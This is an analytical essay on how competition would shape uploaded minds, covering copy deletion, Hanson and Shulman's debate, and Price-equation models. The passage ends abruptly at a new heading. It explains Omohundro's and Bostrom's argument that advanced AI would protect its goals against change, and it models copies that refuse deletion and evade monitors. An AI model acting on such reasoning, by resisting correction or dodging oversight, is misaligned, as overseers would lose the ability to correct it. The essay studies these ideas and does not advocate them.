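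Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), a review of Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em*, gives the example of a surgeon who gets one good night's sleep before being copied. When a copy starts to tire, it finishes its current operation, the hospital deletes it, and a freshly rested copy does the next one, so no copy needs to sleep. Hanson calls copies that last no longer than a working day "spurs" and estimates that they cut costs by a factor of two or three.

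Shulman expects experiments to raise productivity even more than using rested copies would. The gain from rested copies comes only once, whereas improvements from experiments would accumulate. A company could teach thousands or millions of copies of one upload by different methods, use the best performers as the template for the next generation and delete the rest. It could do the same with software changes that mimic drugs or brain surgery. Most of these changes would leave the copy impaired or mentally ill, but a few might make it more productive. Shulman regards the freedom to delete failed copies as essential, because they would otherwise keep using hardware.

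Competition then makes the more productive copies more numerous. Suppose a lineage of willing copies can review 20 contracts per machine per day, and a lineage of self-concerned copies only 10. Competition lowers the price of a review until 20 reviews earn just enough to rent a machine for a day. A self-concerned copy then earns half its rent, so it has to find other income or stop running. Shulman's claim covers only copies that depend on wages. A self-concerned lineage with enough investments could keep running, although it would have less to spend on growth.

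The copies in this argument could still fear death. Some might accept deletion because they think survival is psychological continuity and that a copy saved the night before provides enough of it. Others might believe deletion is the end of them and accept it for a cause. Shulman's example is a soldier willing to die for her country, who might be willing to do so a hundred million times if other copies could take up her projects and commitments. Selection would favour her because she goes through with it, even if she is terrified every time.

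Self-concern could also disappear by choice. Suppose an upload, A, is about to split into B and C and cares equally about both, but not about any other copies. Once they exist, each might care only about itself. A would prefer each to care about the other as much as itself, because that serves both of her future selves best. Shulman concludes that even an upload who cared only about her own future selves would want to train her copies to be less selfish than she is.

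Shulman's most extreme example is a war in which the side that strikes first destroys its enemy but loses 90% of its own population to retaliation. This is a catastrophe for self-concerned individuals, but Shulman thinks a superorganism would regard the losses as no worse than everyday deletion and replacement, because it could rebuild from the remaining 10%. In the venture example, a lineage can tolerate losing 90% of its copies if it is confident that the other 10% will survive, but a small risk of losing every copy is much more serious.

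### Hanson's reply

Hanson replied in 2011 in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He doesn't dispute that deleting short-lived copies is useful, but he thinks property rights, contracts and trade would deliver most of the benefit without any special devotion to a group. Farmers have long faced starvation if their land didn't feed them, and more efficient farmers often displaced them. An upload would have an advantage over these farmers because it could agree to the terms of its life before that life began. It might, for example, agree to start with certain resources and end when it can no longer pay to live. Hanson accepts that there would be some selection for people who take such deals peacefully, but probably much less than a superorganism would need to make its members loyal.

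He also argues that uploads would need enforceable property rights in any case, to protect themselves from theft and enslavement by copies of other people. Once those rights exist, applying them within a lineage takes little extra effort.

His other objection is that what short-lived copies learn is lost when they end. If one central upload sends out only brief copies, nobody becomes a specialist, and there may be no easy way to merge several specialists back into one mind. The copy that is best on average could be much worse at each job than the best copy for that job. Hanson describes the same trade-off in *The Age of Em*, where using spurs (short-lived copies) saves money but gives up chances to learn from their tasks. Jobs that reward years of knowledge would still go to long-lived copies, and a fear of death would cost an employer little in those jobs.

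Shulman and Hanson therefore agree on the direction of selection but disagree about how strong it would be. If Shulman is right, copies who put themselves first would nearly vanish, whereas Hanson's view implies that many copies might dislike the thought of ending, provided they kept their agreements anyway, as most people repay debts they would rather not.

Hanson's reply is convincing for ordinary short tasks, because a copy that has existed for an hour is almost the same person as the one who agreed to the terms. It is less convincing for a copy that has run for a year and made new friends, and least convincing for Shulman's experiments on altered minds. If a company changes how a copy's brain works, the copy may no longer agree with the contract its original signed. The company would then have to enforce the contract against the copy, or look for people so committed that they would keep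 their word even after being altered.

### The dispute over mass deletion

Together, these arguments describe a population of minds that enjoy being alive and that employers delete in enormous numbers. Many people find this hard to believe. Reason's review *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* quotes Hanson's statement in *The Age of Em* that deleting a copy made a few hours ago "could usually be seen as a rather small loss", and responds, "Really?" The reviewer expects a great deal of conflict because each copy would be fully aware and have its own identity. The review also suggests that a rebellion might fail because the makers would give each copy only as much energy and computing time as its task required, leaving little of either for planning an escape.

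Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* discusses copying a mind and switching the copy off later. *Superintelligence 18*, a reading group's guide to part of the book, describes this as "in a sense killing a person". By contrast, Hanson's *The Age of Em* expects uploads to regard a copy that ends after a short task as a part of themselves that they choose not to remember.

He had defended a similar view in a 2008 blog post. According to the summary in *[SEQ RERUN] When Life is Cheap, Death is Cheap*, human cultures have adapted to scenarios such as genocide, and uploads would probably adapt as well. This only weakly supports the prediction that uploads wouldn't mind dying, because people in a culture that has adapted to frequent killing can go on marrying and raising children while all of them still fear being killed next.

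Slate Star Codex gives a better argument, which works even if most uploads would mind being deleted. At least some won't mind, and they will volunteer for the short tasks and outcompete the others. The review also describes a retirement scheme in which thousands of copies pool their savings, and all but one randomly chosen copy disappear on the day they retire. The remaining copy has thousands of times what it could have saved alone. A copy that minded disappearing would have to retire on its own savings.

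This argument works only if some capable people in the pool of uploads are relaxed about deletion and stay relaxed when they wake up as the copy that will be deleted. The philosophers' answers about teletransporters and digital brains don't settle whether such people exist. Shulman himself points out that the teletransporter question concerns a person's future descendants, not siblings copied from the same ancestor.

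A person's willingness to be copied also wouldn't settle whether the copies would fear death. A commenter on *Superintelligence 18* observes that egoists who don't identify with their copies might consent with almost no assurances about what happens to the copies. That is probably true, but the copies would be egoists too, and each would care about itself. An employer who chose people because they consented easily would get a workforce that fought deletion, and would presumably copy someone else after the first batch.

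Critics and defenders are also partly arguing about different things. Even if Hanson is right that most copies would be calm about ending, ending them could still be harmful, because selection could produce minds that don't object to losing something valuable.

### If markets are not competitive

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson usually assumes competitive markets with little regulation. He chooses assumptions either because they seem most likely or because they are simple to analyse, so this one isn't necessarily a forecast. He told Gizmodo that minimum wage laws could force wages up. The book also says that strong global coordination could restrict copying, but that this would require surveillance that is hard to manage.

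A copy that fears ending can support itself much more easily when wages are high. In the contract example, suppose a law keeps the price of a review at twice the competitive level. The self-concerned copy then covers its rent, and the willing copy makes a profit. If the willing lineage can spend that profit on more copies and find work for them, it will make up a growing share of the population, but the fearful lineage need not shrink. If the law also caps the number of copies in each lineage, the shares may not change at all.

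### If somebody else owns the copies

The venture example assumes that a lineage keeps what it earns and decides for itself how many copies to make. If a company owned the copies, it would decide which ones multiplied and could delete them without their consent. It could make an unwilling surgeon operate on five patients and then delete her, as long as she couldn't escape or sabotage the work. The owner would have to pay for guards and supervision if copies feared death, but a copy could no longer turn down the job out of fear.

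In 1994, Hanson warned that pirates who stole just one copy of an upload could secretly duplicate it millions of times and enslave the duplicates, using torture to make them work. In *The Age of Em*, he accepts that slavery is possible but argues that low wages would remove most of the profit, because a free upload would work for little more than the cost of its hardware, which a slave owner would also have to pay.

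This argument assumes that slaves produce no more than free workers do. In a critical review of the book for Econlib (2016), the economist Bryan Caplan asks why the creators of uploads wouldn't motivate them with threats of pain or sudden death. Hanson argues in the book that employers today hardly ever use pain in advanced industrial jobs, which suggests that it isn't useful there. Caplan replies that free workers would quit if employers used pain. Stalin's nuclear scientists feared execution if they failed to produce a bomb in time, and Caplan says this fear was a powerful motivator.

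If Caplan is right, fear could make unfree copies produce more. The threat of deletion works only on copies that mind being deleted, so owners who managed by threats would want to copy fearful people. But Caplan also expects employers to choose humble workaholics who serve without complaint, and such people would need few threats. An owner choosing between a contented workaholic and an equally productive but terrified one would have good reason to copy the contented one, because the terrified one might try to escape.

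Threatening deletion also gives a short-lived copy no reason to work harder if it will be deleted that evening whatever it does. The owner would have to threaten it with something else, such as pain, or let some copies survive as a reward. But if only the best worker in a thousand survived, most copies would have little hope of surviving, and if half survived, the owner would lose much of the saving from replacing tired copies with rested ones.

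The threat would be more effective in long projects, where a worker builds up knowledge over years and is expensive to replace. In a comment under the review, Hanson notes that workers in many jobs learn useful things over time about their customers, tools and suppliers. An owner would want to protect that knowledge, but could do so without relying on the workers' fear of death. Hanson estimates that uploads could afford to save an archive copy at least every five minutes of their own time. The owner could delete a disobedient worker and restart it from a copy saved before the trouble began, losing the work done since then.

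## Evolutionary theory on whether goals would stay fixed

When an owner restores a disobedient uploaded worker from an archive copy, the worker's goals return to what they were when the copy was saved. Repeated restoration could therefore keep goals fixed. Goals could also stay fixed because the copies refuse to let them change. The best-known argument that they would refuse comes from work on artificial intelligence, not uploads.

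### Why an agent would protect its goals

In *The basic AI drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost all sufficiently advanced AI systems would protect their utility functions, the formulas that rank outcomes by how much a system wants them. In a talk the same year, later published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the example of an agent that loves books. If a mutation or a malicious arsonist's suggestion gave it the goal of burning books, it would go on to destroy what it now values. That would be a disaster by its present goal, so it has a reason to prevent the change. The argument requires only that the agent plan ahead, not that it feel fear or self-love.

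Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) limits the argument to final goals, the things an agent wants for their own sake. An agent will routinely change its subgoals as it learns. For example, someone who wants to cure a disease may drop one line of research for another. Bostrom also thinks that for minds that can copy themselves, preserving their goals is more basic than preserving a particular instance. He says it seems otherwise to us because survival is usually one of our final goals. A mind that wanted only to cure the disease could accept deletion if a copy with the same goal carried on.

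So a copy that guards its goals may have less reason to fear its own end, although the claim about uploads is that both traits would evolve together. Omohundro writes in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) that losing one copy matters less when many are running, but that each will usually still want to preserve itself because it is more certain of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'. The strength of that motive would depend on how far the copies had diverged. Copies started this morning from the same saved state have little reason to distrust each other, but after ten years apart they might have good reason to.

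Some philosophers deny that a rational agent has to protect its goals. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* that an agent doesn't fail to do what a goal requires by abandoning it, because it then no longer has the goal. In an online discussion of the paper, a critic simplified one of its examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, and she will lose that desire overnight unless she presses a button. She doesn't press it. She paints on the first day and stops on the second, but by then she no longer wants a blue wall, so she doesn't neglect anything she wants on either day. The critic answers that Marian goes wrong when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants the wall blue then and knowingly gives up the only way of getting it.

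Another participant in the discussion traced the disagreement to how an agent scores its future. Here, s_t is the state of the world on day t, V_0 is the agent's values today, and V_t is its values on day t. An agent that tries to maximise the sum of V_0(s_t) over all future days judges everything by what it wants now, so it will protect its goals. An agent that tries to maximise the sum of V_t(s_t) judges each day by what it will want on that day. The participant pointed out that this second agent would want to switch immediately to goals that are very easy to satisfy. Southan replied that the paper claims only that abandoning a goal isn't irrational, not that agents will do it, and that an agent might have other reasons to keep its goals.

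If some copies protect their goals and others don't care about keeping theirs, selection can act on that difference whether or not the indifferent copies are making a mistake.

### How well the argument fits a human mind

An upload would start with a person's many wants, which often conflict and which change over a lifetime, so it would have no formula to protect. Omohundro expects agents to be pushed towards having one, because inconsistent wants waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will waste time and fuel driving in circles, and a rival can offer them a series of bets that they will accept and are certain to lose. But he also observes that economic competition and evolution only put pressure on weaknesses that competitors are currently exploiting. An upload could therefore keep its other inconsistencies with little disadvantage.

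Where that pressure did operate, it would first change people's goals. Suppose an uploaded lawyer wants a brilliant career and a quiet life, and a competitor keeps winning her clients while she hesitates. To become consistent, she would have to care less about one of these, and she would have settled goals to defend only after that change.

Bostrom accepts that humans often seem happy to let their values drift, perhaps because they don't know exactly what those values are. People may also change their values knowingly, as when someone who doesn't particularly like children decides to have a child, expecting to come to value the child for its own sake. But people do guard some of their values. One participant in the discussion about Marian gives the example of Gandhi, who would presumably resist becoming willing to murder. Other wants seem easier to give up. In a separate exchange in the same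 discussion, a woman called Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever somebody offers it, and decides one night to drop that goal. Most people have both kinds of want, so an upload might refuse any edit that would weaken her love for her daughter but gladly accept one that removed her craving for cake.

Uploads would also have practical reasons to change their goals. Bostrom lists several, and the most relevant here is that others may be able to inspect an agent's goals. An agent that nobody trusts will miss out on good deals, so it might adopt honouring its commitments as a final goal and let others verify the change. For example, if employers could check an upload's motives, an upload looking for work might edit itself to want to keep its promises. Omohundro describes a related exception, which he credits to Shulman, in which an agent gives itself a desire to retaliate against anyone who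 harms it, even when retaliating leaves it worse off, and shows this desire to potential enemies to deter them.

Koene argues from competition rather than rational planning. He thinks a mind needs a self-consistent, survival-oriented reward system to last. Without a fixed purpose rooted in its basic drives, a mind might reason itself into nihilism and become totally passive or end itself, or it might lose to rivals whose rewards depend on resources and survival. Uploads could be particularly vulnerable if they had access to their own reward systems. Omohundro mentions rats with wires in their pleasure centres that gave up food and sex to keep pressing a button. An upload that did the equivalent in its own software would earn nothing, and in a competitive market it would soon be unable to pay for its hardware.

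This is a decent argument for keeping a small core of motives, but it doesn't extend to goals in general. A copy could change its profession, religion and friends without losing its drive to keep running. Koene suspects that human intelligence depends on a finely tuned balance and that most modifications could endanger survival. But he also expects that minds able to adapt their abilities and requirements to many environments will occupy the largest share of the space that intelligent beings come to dominate. Brain emulation appeals to him partly because it would let people gradually and tentatively modify even their reward functions while remaining motivated to survive.

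### Selection and transmission

How common a goal becomes depends on how much faster its holders multiply and how often they lose it. George Price, who helped introduce the evolutionarily stable strategy, published an equation in 1970 that separates these two effects. In words, the change in a population's average for some trait is the sum of a selection term, which is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more offspring, and a transmission term, which reflects how offspring differ from their parents. In symbols:

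Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄

- z is an individual's value for the trait, and z̄ is the population's average.
- w is the number of copies an individual leaves in the next round (including itself, if it continues), and w̄ is the average of w.
- Δz is the difference between the average trait value of an individual's copies and its own value.
- Cov(w, z) is the covariance of w and z, which is positive if individuals with high z tend to leave more copies.
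- E(w Δz) is the average of w times Δz, so that changes count for more in individuals who leave more copies.

Suppose that copies with a certain goal multiply by 1.05 in each round of copying, a rival type multiplies by 1.00, and 2% of the copies with the goal lose it each round and join the rival type. The number with the goal grows by a factor of 1.05 × 0.98 = 1.029 per round, so the goal spreads and the rival type's share shrinks. If 10% lose it, the factor is 1.05 × 0.90 = 0.945 and the goal declines, even though copies with it still multiply faster. Faster copying exactly offsets the losses when about 4.8% lose the goal each round.

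When half of the population has the goal, the selection term adds 1.2 percentage points to its share in the next round. The transmission term subtracts 1.0 points at the 2% loss rate and 5.1 at the 10% rate. Even at the 2% rate, the goal's share would level off at 58%, where copies losing the goal cancel its growth advantage.

Now suppose that a lineage with the goal gives up 1% of its growth to prevent drift altogether. It grows by 1.05 × 0.99 = 1.0395 per round, compared with 1.029 without protection, and since none of its copies change to the rival type, it can come to make up nearly the whole population. Protection brings Δz to zero, which removes the transmission term, while the selection term changes only because of the 1% loss of growth. In this example, a lineage would benefit from protection that reduced its growth by less than 2%.

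But protection also keeps a goal fixed after it has stopped being useful. If conditions change so that the goal yields a growth factor of 0.95, the protected lineage shrinks to 0.95 × 0.99 = 0.9405 of its size each round and can't adapt.

| Type of copy | Growth per round while the goal pays | Growth per round after conditions change |
|---|---|---|
| Goal, 2% lose it | 1.029 | 0.931 |
| Goal, 10% lose it | 0.945 | 0.855 |
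| Goal, protected at a cost of 1% | 1.0395 | 0.9405 |
| Rival type without the goal | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The table counts only copies that still have the goal, so it leaves out an advantage of drift. If two lineages each have 1,000 copies with the goal when conditions change, the protected lineage has about 47 copies left after 50 rounds and is still shrinking. The other lineage, which loses the goal at 2% a round, has only about 28 copies with the goal, but it also has a stable population of around 270 that lost it. Protection preserved the goal slightly better, but drift was much better at preserving the lineage.

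Goal change may also be an improvement rather than a random loss. If copies learn from experience which goals are productive, and the trait we measure is how productive a copy's goals are, then the transmission term is positive, and a lineage that blocked all change would give up a benefit. Selection therefore favours keeping a goal only while it helps its holders multiply, keeping it takes few resources, and change would usually be for the worse. Nobody knows how often uploads would lose their goals, and the difference between 2% and 10% reverses the outcome.

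### Ways of holding goals fixed

Starting every new copy from the same saved state, or snapshot, would be an easy way to keep the transmission term near zero. Shulman suggests examining the loyalties of copies of one snapshot through exhaustive psychological tests, staged situations and direct observation of their software. The results would apply to every later copy of that snapshot. Copies could still develop new values while running, so members of a superorganism would agree to be deleted after a limited time, before their values had changed much.

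Shulman also identifies a commercial reason for wanting stable goals. A group that has paid for expensive improvements to an upload needs to recover the money, but if the improved copies multiply as fast as they can, they drive their own wages down to subsistence. Copies with shared, stable values could voluntarily limit their numbers, without patents or courts. But if their goals drifted, a single copy that came to want many offspring could start a population that undercut all the others, so the group would have good reason to reset its members often.

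A copy reset to a snapshot keeps only the skills it had when the snapshot was taken. A law firm that never updated its snapshot would soon be selling outdated advice. But each time the firm replaced the snapshot with a copy that had learned the new law, it would also keep any changes in that copy's goals. Testing might catch a large change, but small ones could get through at every update and add up.

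Holden Karnofsky considers the same idea for whole societies on his blog, Cold Takes. *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal (Final Section)* describes how a government of digital people could program the virtual environment so that certain things, such as who holds power, could never change. If one of them was about to change, the environment would block the action or return to an earlier state. *Digital People FAQ* calls these "digital resets". A dictator could use them to stay in power forever, and a free society could use them to prevent a dictator from ever taking power.

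Karnofsky, in *Weak point in “most important century”*, adds that such a society could reach extreme stability through digital error correction, by keeping several copies of anything important and using them to undo changes. Suppose a file has three copies, each with an independent 1% chance of damage between checks, and the system always restores the version that most copies share. The file is lost only if at least two copies are damaged between the same two checks, which happens about once in 3,400 checks. With five copies, at least three must be damaged, which happens about once in 100,000 checks.

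This works very well for stored files but less well for running minds. A copy that has worked for a year differs from its snapshot in many ways, most of them useful, and nobody can tell by comparing the two which differences are new skills and which are new values unless they can read values from a brain model. The calculation also assumes that errors are independent. If all five copies hear the same persuasive argument and change their minds, a majority vote among them will confirm the change. To prevent this, the operator would have to keep some copies switched off, and somebody would then have to decide whether the old values or the new ones were the error.

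Karnofsky thinks digital societies could remove many of the things that destabilised earlier regimes, including the deaths of rulers, generational change and shortages of resources. He is least confident that they could remove competition between societies, because a government with total control at home could still be attacked from outside. He suggests that if this competition continues, the most ambitious, hard-working and aggressive digital beings might fill most of the galaxy. A government could fix whatever values it liked only if the competition died down, for example because one society had gained an overwhelming lead, the great powers had divided up the territory by treaty, or defence had proved easier than attack.

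In Karnofsky's account, governments can lock in values of their choice once bad choices no longer put them at a competitive disadvantage, so lock-in isn't an example of competition favouring fixed goals. He thinks lock-in might eventually happen because a society can adopt it at any time but may never be able to leave it afterwards. This reasoning doesn't depend on growth rates either. If the chance of adopting lock-in were 1% per century, the probability of it happening within 100 centuries would be about 63%. Karnofsky describes his earlier treatment of the subject as "pretty hand-wavy" and says he is far from confident in the later one.

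### Why competition might favour pliable people

Hanson drew nearly the opposite conclusion about goals in his 1994 article. He agrees that copying passes on values much more reliably than parenting does. But in his model, falling wages soon leave a population descended from the few original uploads with the most extreme values, so little variation remains among the original types for selection to act on. After that, he says, values can evolve only as fast as they drift with age or adjust to extreme circumstances. Investors could speed this up by lending to capable people with "extreme and pliable values", whom he considers the most likely to repay. Pliability would presumably help them repay by letting them adapt to whatever work paid.

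In the earlier example, a pliable lineage can outgrow the protected one if conditions change. Suppose the pliable lineage spends 3% of its growth on retraining, so that it always has a goal that yields a growth factor of 1.05. It grows by 1.05 × 0.97 = 1.0185 per round and reaches 2.5 times its original size after 50 rounds. If conditions stay the same, the protected lineage reaches 6.9 times its original size, but if conditions turn against its goal after 25 rounds, it ends up at 0.57 times. Hanson expects an upload economy to grow and change very quickly, which would favour the pliable lineage. Some jobs might change little, however, and a lineage of contract lawyers might do well for a long time with its original goal.

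Hanson thinks that after a few hundred or a few thousand years of experience, uploads might go mad or gradually become unable to learn. Investors might then pay to train only copies below some critical age, and return to younger saved states when they needed a new skill. They would do this to get workers who could still learn, but it would also undo any change of values in the older copies. The younger states would presumably be pliable.

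Copies might also change on purpose. Hanson claims that identical twins who live together differ more from each other than twins raised apart, and infers that an upload in a family of a million copies would try even harder to be different, including in its values. He gives no source for the claim about twins. Even if it is right, a twin who takes up the drums because her sister plays the piano may not have changed what matters most to her.

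Copying would make it much easier to find out what a change of values is like. Today, someone who wonders whether years of meditation would make them a better person has to meditate for years to find out. In the world of digital people that Cold Takes describes, they could have a copy do it, perhaps at high speed. If they liked the result, they could make sure that all their future copies descended from someone who had done the same. People could also send copies to think hard about what they want from life and report back. A cautious person who would never risk such a change directly might accept it after meeting the copy who had tried it.

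Investors could run such experiments too. Hanson warns that they might use crude methods, such as the equivalent of drugs or even torture, and start again from an identical copy after each attempt. He doesn't advocate this and suspects it would be unnecessary, because ordinary human values are varied and flexible enough. Shulman is more worried. If an alteration makes copies more productive but risks insanity or changed values, competition could force nearly everyone to adopt it. He thinks the population could eventually hold values that earlier humans and uploads would have found worthless.

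Shulman's two arguments are consistent if we distinguish running copies from the snapshots they start from. Resets would keep the running copies' goals nearly constant while a snapshot was in use. Then a better version would come out, perhaps with somewhat different goals, and every other lineage would have to match it to keep up. The copies' goals might therefore show no drift over a month but differ between snapshots taken ten years apart.

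### Refusing edits without having a closed mind

"Resisting goal change" can mean stopping other people from changing your goals or never changing them yourself. Many people do the first but not the second. Someone might fight any attempt to brainwash her and still give up her religion after thinking about it for a year.

The case for expecting the first trait to spread is much stronger. If a pirate steals a copy and edits it to enjoy working for him, he gets its earnings and its original lineage gets nothing. A lineage that guarded against such theft would lose fewer copies and could still be open to argument and experience. A lineage that never changed its mind would avoid some bad changes but miss every good one. Even an agent devoted to its present goals might accept a partial change as the lesser evil. *Rational agents have universal drives* gives the example of criminal systems that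 may agree to add respect for the law to their utility functions to avoid imprisonment, since most of what they want is safer that way.

The distinction is harder to apply when the change comes through persuasion. An employer could give a copy carefully chosen experiences, restart it whenever it reacts badly, and keep the version that comes to agree with the employer. This edits the copy as much as altering it directly would, but the version that is kept would remember only a series of good reasons for changing its mind.

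If owners decide which copies multiply, they may not want either trait in full. An owner would want workers who resist rivals' attempts to win them over but accept the owner's own edits. A copy that resisted every edit would be hard to retrain when the market changed, so the owner would probably copy someone more cooperative. Selection under ownership could therefore produce minds whose goals seem fixed to outsiders but change with each of the owner's updates.

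## Tests of whether the process would reach a stable equilibrium

If an owner's updates keep changing what uploaded workers want, the population may never settle. Whether that counts against the claim depends on which of three things "stable" means. A trait is uninvadable (an evolutionarily stable strategy, as defined earlier) if no rare alternative can spread once nearly everyone has it. A population is resilient if it returns to the same mix after a shock. An era is durable if it lasts a long time, for whatever reason.

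A population can have one of these properties without the others. In the earlier hardware example with costly fights, rare rivals could invade a population in which every copy holds out or one in which every copy gives way, but the mixture with two thirds holdouts is resilient. If an accident deleted half of the holdouts, the remaining ones would do better than the copies that give way, and their share would climb back to two thirds. A strict ban on copying could make an era durable even though selection would disrupt the population within weeks of its repeal.

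The claim that uploads would evolve to fear death and keep fixed goals requires that copies without these traits can't spread in a population where nearly everyone has them. We can test this by imagining a few copies of one type in a population where nearly everyone is of the other type, and asking which type leaves more copies per head. The following tests use invented numbers to show which facts the answer depends on.

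### Fear of being ended against acceptance

Two types of copy from the earlier discussion of wages will both work for the cost of their hardware, 10 a day, but the death-averse type accepts deletion at the end of a job only if the employer also pays 30 to its relatives. If employers hire whichever type is cheaper for the same amount of work, and a lineage makes one copy for each job it wins, then the lineage's payoff is the number of jobs it wins.

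On one-day jobs, if most copies fear being ended, a rare copy that accepts it underbids them and wins every job it bids for. If most copies accept being ended, a rare copy that fears it wins no jobs. So for short jobs, a population that accepts being ended is stable, while one that fears it can be invaded by copies that don't.

The result can change for long jobs if fear makes a worker more useful. Suppose copies that fear death take more care of themselves and their equipment, and so get 2% more done.

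| Length of job | Cost of the work from a death-averse copy | Cost of the same work from an accepting copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 39 | 10 |
| 150 days | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 300 days | 2,971 | 3,000 |

Each type can now invade a population of the other. Death-averse copies take the jobs that last more than 150 days, accepting copies take the shorter ones, and the population settles into a mixture that depends on how much of each kind of work there is. The mixture can recover from a setback to either type, because each is still cheaper for its own jobs. But it depends entirely on the death-averse copies' 2% advantage. Without that, accepting copies are cheaper for jobs of every length, and nobody knows whether fear would make uploads work better or worse.

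A third type of copy might destabilise the mixture. These copies mind being ended in proportion to what they would lose, so losing the day since their last saved state would hardly bother them, but losing a year would bother them a lot. Hanson expects evolution to favour an attitude close to this. These copies could compete for both short and long jobs, so when demand moved from one to the other, they would change jobs while the specialists sat idle.

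Fear of losing the whole lineage does better in this test. In the earlier example, where all of a lineage's ventures succeed or fail together, the best stake was 12.5% of its wealth each round. A lineage that always stakes more can pull ahead during a lucky streak, but over many rounds, lineages that always stake more or always stake less almost certainly fall behind one that stakes 12.5%. That degree of caution is therefore uninvadable as long as the odds stay the same.

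### A member of a superorganism that refuses deletion

The superorganisms Shulman describes depend on members who accept deletion when their tasks end. Suppose one member refuses, hides among the group's machines and starts duplicating itself. Assume the loyal copies earn enough for their numbers to grow by 5% per round, and each undetected refuser makes one duplicate of itself per round. The group's monitors catch and delete each refuser with probability d before it can duplicate.

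If the monitors catch a fraction d of refusers each round, a refuser leaves on average 2(1 − d) copies in the next round, and a loyal member leaves 1.05. Refusal spreads if 2(1 − d) is greater than 1.05, so the monitors must catch at least 47.5% of refusers each round to stop it. If they catch none, one refuser becomes more than a thousand in ten rounds. A much simpler defence is to control the copying. If the group's machines start new copies only from the official saved state, a refuser can keep itself running but can't multiply, and its share of the group shrinks even without monitors.

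Selection between groups opposes selection within them. Refusers occupy machines without doing the group's work, so a group they overrun can't pay its rent and loses its customers to a group with better control. Animals face a similar conflict with cancer. The groups that survived would probably be those that kept tight control over who could start a copy.

All this assumes that refusal starts with one copy. But because the members are copies of the same person, an argument that persuades one to refuse may persuade thousands at about the same time. Suppose that loyal members do the monitoring, so that the chance of catching a refuser is 95% multiplied by the loyal share of the group. When 99% are loyal, the group catches 94% of refusers each round, and refusal dies out. If more than half of the group refuses at once, the chance of being caught falls below 47.5%, and refusal spreads. Loyalty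 is therefore stable against a rare refuser but not against a large shock. Deleting members before their values diverge, as Shulman suggests, would help against slow drift but much less against a persuasive argument, because the replacements would start from the same saved state and find the argument just as convincing.

### Fixed goals after conditions change

For the third test, we can reuse the growth rates from the earlier discussion of goals. Each round, a lineage that protects its goal grows to 1.0395 times its size if the goal is advantageous and shrinks to 0.9405 times its size if it isn't. An adaptable lineage, which gives up some growth to retrain, grows to 1.0185 times its size in either case.

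While the fixed goal helps copies spread, adaptable copies can't invade. If they start at 1% of the population, they fall to about 0.02% after 200 rounds. But if they start at 1% just as the goal stops helping, they make up more than half of the population after 58 rounds. Each type is therefore uninvadable under one set of conditions. If conditions keep switching, the adaptable lineage wins in the long run when the goal fails to help in more than about 20% of rounds, and the fixed-goal lineage wins below that threshold.

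A long calm period could eliminate the adaptable copies before anyone needed them, since at 0.02% of a population of 5,000 there would be only one. An animal species would lose the trait permanently, but an upload with no running copies might still be saved in an archive, and somebody could restart it when conditions changed. Uploads could therefore face the same rival repeatedly, which makes it harder for any trait to win permanently.

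### Whether exact copying leaves enough variation

In all three tests, we assumed that a rival type turns up. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a reason to doubt this in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007). The essay is about companies and tiny self-copying machines, but its argument applies to anything that copies itself almost perfectly. Perry Metzger had argued that selection pressure exists wherever resources are limited and competitors can pass on their characteristics, and that getting rid of Darwinian evolution would be like getting rid of gravitation. Yudkowsky responded by asking how much pressure there is.

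According to the Price equation, selection changes a trait's average only through the trait's covariance with reproduction. If the members of a population hardly differ, the covariance is tiny, even if the small differences predict reproduction perfectly. Yudkowsky imagines a machine that copies itself every 1,000 seconds and another that takes 999.99999 seconds because of a lucky assembly error that its offspring inherit. The faster machine would take about 3,200 years to get one copying cycle ahead.

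Yudkowsky also distinguishes between a single round of sorting and cumulative selection. Short-lived stars are less likely to be visible in the night sky, but this doesn't make future stars last longer. A gene with a 3% advantage can spread through a population over 768 generations, after which another gene that depends on it can arise. Complex adaptations develop in this way, which requires accurate inheritance, substantial variation and frequent births over many generations.

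Selection would use up the variation that uploads start with, then stall unless new variation appeared. Suppose that copying is exact and that ten founder lineages start at equal size and grow by factors of 1.00, 1.01 and so on up to 1.09 per round. After 200 rounds, the fastest lineage makes up about 84% of the population and the second fastest about 13%. The average growth factor has risen from 1.045 to 1.088 and can never exceed 1.09. By then, each round raises the average only about a fortieth as much as the first round did.

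If the fastest founder happened to fear death, most copies would now fear it too. But selection among exact copies can't make any copy fear death more than the most fearful founder did, or produce an elaborate defence against changes of goal if no founder had one.

Yudkowsky and his opponents are partly talking about different things. The ten lineages meet the three basic conditions for natural selection, which Boudry and Friederich (2025), in *The Selfish Machine*, credit to the biologist Richard Lewontin. Yudkowsky's longer list gives the conditions for producing complex adaptations. But simple changes can also matter enormously, as a commenter on his essay points out. If self-copying machines have a circuit that stops them from copying at some point, a single machine with a broken circuit could overrun everything in one step of selection. Humans already fear death, so one step might be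 enough to make that trait common among uploads.

The main reply to Yudkowsky is that experience, training and editing would keep producing new differences between copies. Faulty emulation could also add variation. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo, argues that if simulated neurons learned by slightly wrong rules, an upload would gradually diverge from the original person, much as people change under long-term exposure to a drug.

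Metzger had already replied to an earlier version of Yudkowsky's conditions in a 2004 mailing-list message, *Re: Darwinian dynamics unlikely to apply to superintelligence*. He argued that any change creates classes of competitors, and that death will stay frequent, especially when less prepared entities meet better prepared ones. Uploads would have plenty of births and deaths if most were copies that last only a few hours, as MIT IDE's *Q&A with Robin Hanson* describes. But if the copies all start from the same saved state, those births add no new variation for selection to act on.

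The source of the variation also affects how fast the population changes. If a chance change in one copy in a million raises its growth factor from 1.09 to 1.10, its descendants need about 1,500 rounds to reach half of the population. If an engineer makes the same change and the owner installs it in every copy, the change spreads in one round. Editing therefore weakens Yudkowsky's objection that there is too little variation, but it strengthens a related point of his. He thinks complex features of companies come mostly from human intelligence, with bankruptcy adding only a little selection afterwards. The traits of heavily edited uploads would similarly come more from their designers than from competition.

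### A model of programs that design their successors

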